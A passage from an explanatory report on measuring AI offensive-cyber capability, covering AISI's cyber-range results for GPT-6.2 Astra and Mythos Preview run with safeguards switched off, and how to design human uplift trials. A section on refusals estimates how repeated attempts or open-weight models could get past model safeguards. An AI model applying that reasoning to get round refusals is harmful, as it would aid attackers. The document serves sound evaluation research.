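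AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step chain described earlier. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. By May, a newer version had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. AISI called both versions Mythos Preview, so a model's name may not identify exactly which version an evaluator tested.

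### Zero Energy

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted way in. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and has three separately managed Windows networks. The models started without login details and had to gain administrative control of the research network.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that the range took five months to build and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI, whose specialists designed this tier, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

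The results appeared on 1 December 2026 in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. The times and costs below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

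Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, attributes GPT-6 Astra's missing twelfth run to an unrelated infrastructure problem. Even twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but the range clearly separates the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is at the floor. Both Astra models are at the ceiling, so completion rates can't separate them, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third as long as GPT-6 Astra. Comparing times is fair here because every completed run by either model succeeded.

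AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better agent software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. This reasonably describes the models' abilities, but the range was also easier than AISI intended. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI also switched off a Windows feature that helps protect login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards.

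Other conditions differ from those a real attacker would face. AISI disabled the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security staff or defensive AI responded to the intrusion. The network was small, had no real users, and didn't use the cloud services that most organisations rely on. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that helped review the range, says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that they also don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. But Haigh notes that many real company networks may be less secure than Zero Energy.

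AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The runs show what someone might obtain by giving a model this task with safeguards off, but not how many people could do that or what they could have done without AI.

Independent tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra also outperforms GPT-5.6 Sol outside this range. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, including some in widely used software.

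### Hard for people, easy for AI

One reverse-engineering task took a human expert about 12 hours and GPT-5.5 about 10 minutes. A trial designer who relied on the expert's time would reject the task as impossible in a one-day session. That is probably true for participants without AI, but a participant with an agent might finish early in the session. The task would then move from the floor, where almost nobody solves it, to the ceiling, where almost everybody does.

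Given enough tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at the six AISI tasks that take people longest, but it failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-level tasks. Human time and human skill level are both reasonable measures of difficulty for people, but here they give quite different impressions of what the model can do.

The Cooling Tower range tests attacks on industrial equipment, and the first version of Mythos Preview failed it. But the model got stuck in the office-computing part of the range, so AISI cautions that the failure doesn't necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems.

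### If the agent always succeeds

The effect of a very capable agent on a human trial can be calculated. Let p₀ be the unaided solve rate, a the agent's success rate when it works alone, and q the share of the AI group who manage to hand the task over. Suppose that people who can't hand it over do as well as they would have done without AI, and that people whose agent fails then try the task themselves. Only those who would otherwise have failed can add to the number of successes, so

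Uplift = q × a × (1 − p₀)

If the agent always succeeds and everyone hands over the task properly, a and q are both 1, and the uplift is 1 − p₀, the unaided group's failure rate. Researchers could calculate it from the control group without giving anyone an AI model. A far stronger model would produce the same number, so the trial would show nothing about the model except that it solves the task.

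The next table uses invented figures for novices who solve the task 5% of the time without AI and specialists who solve it 60% of the time.

| Agent's success rate alone | Share of people who hand the task over | Uplift for novices | Uplift for specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 47.5 points | 20 points |
| 100% | 100% | 95 points | 40 points |
| 100% | 50% | 47.5 points | 20 points |

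An unreliable agent that everybody can use produces the same uplift as a perfect one that only half can use. Completion rates from a human trial can't distinguish these cases, but AI-alone runs can, because they measure the agent's success rate separately. Specialists also gain fewer points than novices in every row, although the agent is equally good and usable for both groups. A researcher could easily mistake this difference for skill-levelling.

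For RAND's harder chains, p₀ was close to zero and the later agent solved every challenge. If RAND repeated the trial with that agent, the uplift would roughly equal q, and the trial would mostly measure how many people could install and use Claude Code.

The formula assumes that the ability to hand over a task is unrelated to hacking skill, but the people who can set up an agent may be the ones who would have succeeded anyway. In an extreme case, if half of the specialists can use the perfect agent and everyone in that half would have solved the task without it, the uplift is zero instead of 20 points. The formula also leaves out successes that need both the person and the agent, so an AI-alone score isn't an upper limit on what people can achieve with AI.

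### What still separates people from agents

Human trials are still worth running on saturated tiers if q is well below 1. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people may find it daunting to install and run Claude Code, though they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can explain how to do it. Their own runs also needed a little human attention when a process stalled. This is easy for a researcher, but a beginner may not be able to tell a stalled process from a slow one.

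Some people will also delegate badly. They may distrust the agent and interrupt it or insist on doing a step by hand, or they may trust it too much and accept a false claim of success. Having an agent didn't guarantee results at NeuroGrid, where more than a quarter of the active AI-assisted teams solved nothing, though some of them may hardly have tried.

Refusals may be a larger barrier. AISI switched off the safeguards for Zero Energy, but a member of the public can't. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. But an attacker would need the model to keep complying throughout a long attack, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk.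 The stronger model could therefore produce less uplift than the weaker one on the same task.

Attackers can avoid some of these restrictions by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2026, AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Cost isn't much of an obstacle, since a range test using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also reports that safety measures do little to hold back the open models. Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Refusals may therefore delay access to a given level of ability by months, and a trial that includes refusals measures uplift only for people who keep using closed models.

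### Estimating uplift from benchmark scores

Some researchers try to infer uplift from AI-alone results without running a human trial. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model estimates annual economic damage from the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm from each successful attack. The researchers first estimated these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI, then estimated how the quantities would change if AI could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

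Expert judgement links benchmark scores to uplift. For one of the nine scenarios, nine cybersecurity specialists gave estimates with ranges of uncertainty, discussed their disagreements, and estimated again. Murray and colleagues also used language models as simulated experts to produce estimates on a larger scale, and a human specialist checked these for implausible values. A computer simulation then drew many random values from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of total risk.

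According to the models, the AI systems of the time increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The models didn't show a consistent difference in how much AI helped low-level and high-level attackers. This is somewhat at odds with the skill-levelling that the controlled trials seemed to find, but the trials record whether people complete a task, while the models also cover how many people attack and how much damage they do, which no laboratory experiment could measure.

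Because the method states each assumption as a number, a critic can dispute one estimate without rejecting the whole model. But an expert who sees that AI can solve a Cybench task still has to guess how many criminals would use AI, and how well. The overoptimistic forecasts for the large biology trial show how wrong such guesses can be. Hacking specialists may be better at predicting how attackers behave, but there is little trial evidence to check their predictions.

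The experts' estimates of uplift varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the method's estimates are least certain for the most capable models. Experts simulated with a language model expressed less uncertainty than the human experts, especially at high levels of AI ability, and often predicted less uplift for quantities such as the number of attackers. Their narrower ranges aren't evidence of accuracy, since copies of a language model may share the same mistakes.

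This method also saturates once an AI system reliably solves every task in both benchmarks. Its scores can't rise further, so a much stronger system would receive the same risk estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. Their framework would be more useful with harder benchmarks and trial data on how many people can get an agent to do the work.

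## Choosing tiers for novices and experts

An AI-alone run shows whether an agent can do a task, and a technical description suggests why the task might be hard, but neither measures how many novices or experts would solve it unaided. A team designing an uplift trial needs all three kinds of information to choose tasks that leave each group room to improve.

### From candidate tasks to measured tiers

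The team starts with more tasks than it needs and records each one's bug class, target, defences, hints and number of steps. These properties don't determine the tier, but the team can use them to decide what to change if a task proves too hard or too easy. For example, it might switch off a mitigation or stop telling participants where the bug is.

The team also has to define who counts as a novice and who counts as an expert. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* requires participants to meet a minimum and a maximum level of education or experience. The maximum matters for novices because a few experienced hobbyists could account for most of the successes on a hard task. A skills test is more reliable than asking people to rate themselves. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), a study of how human attackers behave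 inside a small-business network, used a skills test to decide who could take part and in which division.

Participants' skill with AI needs separate attention. One of the 16 practitioners interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) expects little uplift among people who have never used a chatbot, but thinks they might succeed after six months of learning. Hong and colleagues gave everyone in their biology trial four hours of AI training before assigning them to groups, so the training couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

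Next, the team pilots the tasks on unaided people from each group. If a task is close to the ideal difficulty, piloting it on 30 people gives its difficulty to within about 0.75 units on the Rasch scale, and piloting it on 10 people gives it to within about 1.3 units. That is usually precise enough, because a task one unit too hard or too easy needs 80 people per arm, instead of 62, to detect a one-unit gain.

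Pilot tests can still make a task look easier than it is. Hong and colleagues consulted experts and ran pilot tests, but novices found the protocols considerably harder than either had suggested. Few people passed the preliminary pipetting exercise at first, so the researchers added an easier pass mark on the second day, which let more participants move on. The researchers recommend larger pilots or longer trials.

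The AI-alone runs come last, shortly before the trial, because a new model can quickly make them out of date. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats three conditions as necessary: people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. Without the AI-alone runs, researchers can't tell whether a participant worked with the AI or just passed on its answer.

AI-alone runs also help the team guess how much AI might help novices. Suppose novices solve a task 18% of the time and an agent solves it 80% of the time. If every novice with AI can hand the task to the agent, about 84% will succeed, a gain of roughly three units of ability. If only a quarter can, about 35% will succeed, a gain of slightly less than one unit. The team should plan for both possibilities.

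It can then sort the tasks into tiers by their measured solve rates, separately for each group.

### A design for two groups

In the earlier illustration, novices have an ability of −2 and experts +2. Tasks best reveal a gain of 1 at difficulty −1.5 for novices and 2.5 for experts, and a gain of 3 at −0.5 and 3.5, respectively. The design below uses all four difficulties, plus a task of difficulty 0.5 that both groups attempt. The last column assumes an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1.

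| Group | Task difficulty | Without AI | With AI, gain of 1 | With AI, gain of 3 | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | −1.5 | 38% | 62% | 92% | 62 |
| Novices | −0.5 | 18% | 38% | 82% | 80 |
| Novices | 0.5 (common) | 8% | 18% | 62% | 152 |
| Experts | 0.5 (common) | 82% | 92% | 99% | 152 |
| Experts | 2.5 | 38% | 62% | 92% | 62 |
| Experts | 3.5 | 18% | 38% | 82% | 80 |

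The team doesn't know how large the gain will be, so giving all the novices only the first task is risky. That task would suit a gain of 1, but strong AI systems would bunch together near its ceiling. On the common task, systems that added three and four units would take novices to 62% and 82%, which are easier to tell apart. The easier tasks protect against recruiting people who turn out to be weaker than those in the pilot.

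Spreading people across tiers requires a larger sample. If each novice has time for only one task, measuring a gain of 1 separately on all three tasks takes 294 people per arm, nearly five times as many as measuring it on the first task alone. The team can instead divide a smaller number of people evenly among the tasks and estimate one overall gain in ability. This takes about 38% more people than giving everyone the ideal task, but it relies on AI adding the same amount at every tier.

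If everyone attempts all three tasks in random order, 152 people per arm are enough for separate estimates. Studying both novices and experts still requires 608 people, half of them experts, and several sessions per person. Actual studies are often much smaller. Between 19 and 22 people completed each two-day round of *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*. With 20 people per arm, a study could reliably detect only gains of about 40 percentage points or more, even with an ideal task.

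### Common tasks and balanced subjects

The common task lets researchers put both groups on one scale, much as exam boards include a few identical questions in two different papers. If 8% of novices and 82% of experts solve the common task unaided, the groups are about four logits (units of log-odds) apart in ability. Researchers can then estimate how much harder the experts' other tasks are than the novices', even though no novice attempted them.

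Testing that scale takes more than one common task. If the groups are four units apart on a web task but only one unit apart on a memory corruption task, a single number doesn't describe hacking skill well, and the team would need to report the two subjects separately.

Common tasks also allow the fairest comparison of what AI does for each group, because only the people differ. But they are inefficient, because a common task is too hard for most novices and too easy for most experts. Suppose AI gives novices a gain of two units and experts a gain of one. Detecting that difference on the common task alone would take more than 1,200 people, compared with about 610 if each group attempted the task best suited to detecting a gain of one unit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a rule of thumb that comparing effects between groups takes about four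 times as many people as measuring the main effect. A sensible compromise is to measure gains mostly on tailored tasks and keep a few common ones as a check.

Each tier also needs a similar mix of bug classes. If the easy tier is all web injection and the hard tier is all memory corruption, a larger gain on easy tasks could mean only that the AI helps more with web bugs. A team can avoid this by putting a simple overflow in the easy tier and an obscure injection in the hard one. Each tier should include at least two tasks of each class, so that one unusual task doesn't determine the result for its class. Three tiers and two classes then require twelve tasks, which is too many for one person, but researchers can assign each participant a random, balanced subset.

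### Credit for partial progress

Milestone scoring keeps a hard task informative when few people finish it, but only if the milestones come early enough. Hong and colleagues chose one milestone for each laboratory task before the trial, but most came late in the procedure, so they barely distinguished people who had made a good start from people who had hardly begun. A later step-by-step analysis was more informative.

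In a cyber trial, the team should define milestones by what the participant achieves, such as running a command on the target, rather than by the route they take. Otherwise, someone who finds an unexpected route could complete the attack and still lose points.

Gains in the early stages may never lead to a completed attack. In a ten-stage chain, for example, novices might reach stage 2 on average without AI and stage 4 with it, while nobody gets past stage 6, where they have to write an exploit. AI would have doubled the average score without producing any more completed attacks, so a headline about the doubled score would be misleading even though it was accurate.

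The early progress could still matter if people ran out of time, or if a later model can write the exploit. The best way to find out is to let some participants begin at stage 6 with the earlier work already done. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend splitting a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Their proinsulin pilot shows why, since six of the ten volunteers never reached the third day's work on the first attempt. Nine passed the first day's work, but only four of those nine passed the second day's, and all four then passed the third.

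Aguirre and colleagues similarly advise researchers to focus on bottleneck tasks, where a little uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks. A trial report should therefore give the share of people who reached each stage, as well as the number who completed the attack.

### Time limits and unfinished attempts

A time limit is part of a task's difficulty. Suppose half of the participants would finish a task within eight hours, and about two thirds would take between four and sixteen hours. With a four-hour limit, only 16% would finish. Cutting the limit from eight hours to four would make the task about 1.7 units harder, a larger change than the AI produces in the illustration.

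It's usually better to set a long time limit and record when each person finishes, so researchers can work out how many people succeeded within two, four or eight hours. They should choose the main cutoff in advance. However, people who know they have eight hours may work differently from people who have two.

If someone hasn't finished after eight hours, researchers know only that their finishing time is more than eight hours. Statisticians call such an observation censored. The Kaplan–Meier method still uses it by counting each person for as long as researchers observed them.

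Suppose five people start a task. One finishes after two hours, one finishes after three, one has to leave at four because of a power cut, one finishes after six, and one is still working at eight. Counting the person who left as a failure gives a solve rate of 60%, and excluding them gives 75%. For the Kaplan–Meier estimate, 60% of the group have not finished after three hours. One of the two people still working at six hours then finishes, which halves the unfinished share to 30% and gives an estimated solve rate of 70%.

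This calculation assumes that the person who left had the same chance of finishing as those who stayed. This is reasonable if they left because of a power cut, but not if they gave up because they were stuck. Researchers should record why people leave and normally count those who give up as unfinished at the full time limit.

The choice of which participants to count can change a conclusion. Hong and colleagues' main analysis counted everyone and found a 13.6-point gain in growing cells (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the gain was 17 points (p = 0.025). Their finishing times also need careful interpretation because participants worked on several tasks at once, so a late finish might only mean that someone had started with another task.

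### Measurable tasks or realistic ones

Researchers disagree about whether to match tasks to the participants or to real attacks. Some favor matching the participants because a trial is uninformative if its tasks can't show AI's effect. Almost nobody completed RAND's harder attack chains, for example, so the results revealed little about what AI had added. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore give more weight to how well a task separates the groups than to how closely it resembles a real threat, though they put safety above both.

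The argument for realism is that a precise answer about an irrelevant task is worthless. A practitioner working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) supports this view with the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal information. Language models could write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group did record a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. Attackers were probably limited by something other than writing the emails, so researchers could have measured a large gain in email writing and learned little about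 the danger.

Those figures are old, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt AI. The general point still holds, because uplift on one step matters only if that step limits real attackers.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing whether uplift on a safe substitute task predicts uplift on the dangerous one. Researchers would rate both tasks on 18 scales, such as complexity and required expertise, and calculate how similar they are. The proposal is at an early stage, and its standard of proof is inconsistent. In the main text, they suggest that the substitute should explain more than 25% of the variation in results, but in the appendix they require a correlation of at least 0.25, which explains only about 6%.

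Cyber researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can legally attack a copy of real software on an isolated network, which can be very close to a real attack. They can divide a realistic attack into segments and adjust the starting point or the hints until each segment suits a group. This keeps the content realistic and the effects measurable. Researchers can't tell from the segments alone whether anyone could complete the whole attack, so a few participants should attempt that too.

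As another compromise, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making a realistic procedure harder with time limits, missing supplies or mislabelled samples. This takes less effort than searching for an ideal task, but AI may handle an invented obstacle unusually well or badly. The trial would then partly measure the AI's ability to deal with that obstacle.

### Statistical power or rich description

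A second dispute is about what counts as evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so they want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. On the ideal task for a gain of 1, this raises the number of people per arm from 62 to 102. *Principles and Guidelines* gives more weight to false alarms and recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims. Meeting both standards would take 156 people per arm.

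Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to use an equivalence test before claiming that AI made no important difference. The researchers choose a margin in advance, say 10 percentage points, and run two one-sided tests. These check whether the data rule out a gain of 10 points or more and a loss of 10 points or more, which a non-significant result on an ordinary test doesn't establish.

However, an equivalence test can give false reassurance if the task is too hard. If AI has no effect and 38% of people solve the task unaided, the test needs about 400 people per arm for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. If only 5% solve it unaided, about 80 per arm are enough, because results vary less when the success rate is near zero. But an AI that added a full unit of ability would raise that 5% only to 12.5%, which is within the margin. Researchers should therefore set the margin in odds, or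 set a different margin for each tier.

The framework's preferred measure, the risk ratio, also works poorly on tasks that are too easy or too hard for people without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of a worrying effect, but that is impossible on any task that more than 20% of people solve unaided. If only people with AI solve the task, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that AI has created a new capability. In a trial with 20 people per arm, one success with AI and none without it would give an infinite ratio, but could easily be luck.

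Romero-Severson and colleagues reject formal significance tests for uplift studies because, they argue, people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record many details about how people work, including the number and type of mistakes at each stage. In their early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A success rate wouldn't have revealed this. The observation also suggests that models could refuse to give instructions for specific laboratory equipment as a safeguard. They add that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from such studies.

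This is a strong reason to observe people closely, but a much weaker reason to do without statistical power. Detailed notes on five people can show how AI helped or hindered them, but not that it would rarely help others. Romero-Severson and colleagues themselves prefer larger studies, other things being equal. For a determined attacker who has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest at least 100 people in the AI group, to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. The chance of giving up is only loosely related to the chance of success, and a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of producing at least one such success. Still, 100 is close to the number that the 95% standard requires on an ideal task.

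A team can satisfy much of both positions by choosing one main outcome for each group, recruiting enough people to measure it, and keeping full records of what everyone did. If it can't recruit enough people, it should present the work as a study of how people use AI and make no claim about safety.

### Reporting a null result

Researchers who report that AI made no significant difference need to give the unaided solve rate, the AI-alone rate and the smallest gain the trial could reliably detect, separately for each tier and group. The following invented trial has 60 people per arm and shows no significant uplift in any tier or group. The last column assumes 80% power.

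| Group and tier | Without AI | AI alone | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, easy tier | 38% | 90% | 25 points |
| Novices, hard tier | 2% | 0% | 14 points |
| Experts, easy tier | 92% | 90% | None |

On the novices' easy tier, the trial had a good chance of detecting a large gain, and the agent could usually do the task. The novices probably had trouble using it, so a simpler interface might change the result even with the same model. On the hard tier, the agent always failed, but the trial would also have missed many useful gains. A rise from 2% to 6% would triple the number of successful novices, and the trial would probably not detect it. For the experts, even a perfect score with AI would often not have reached statistical significance, so the null result is almost no evidence that AI doesn't help them.

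The report should also give the time limit, the rules for hints and retries, and what the control group could use. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that AI companies' reports often omit whether participants had a day or a week. *Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for stating results, covering the population, the task, the form of AI access, the comparison, the study period, and the estimated effect with its confidence interval. The interval is especially useful after a null result because it shows which gains are still consistent with the data, whereas the smallest detectable gain describes only what the trial could have found.
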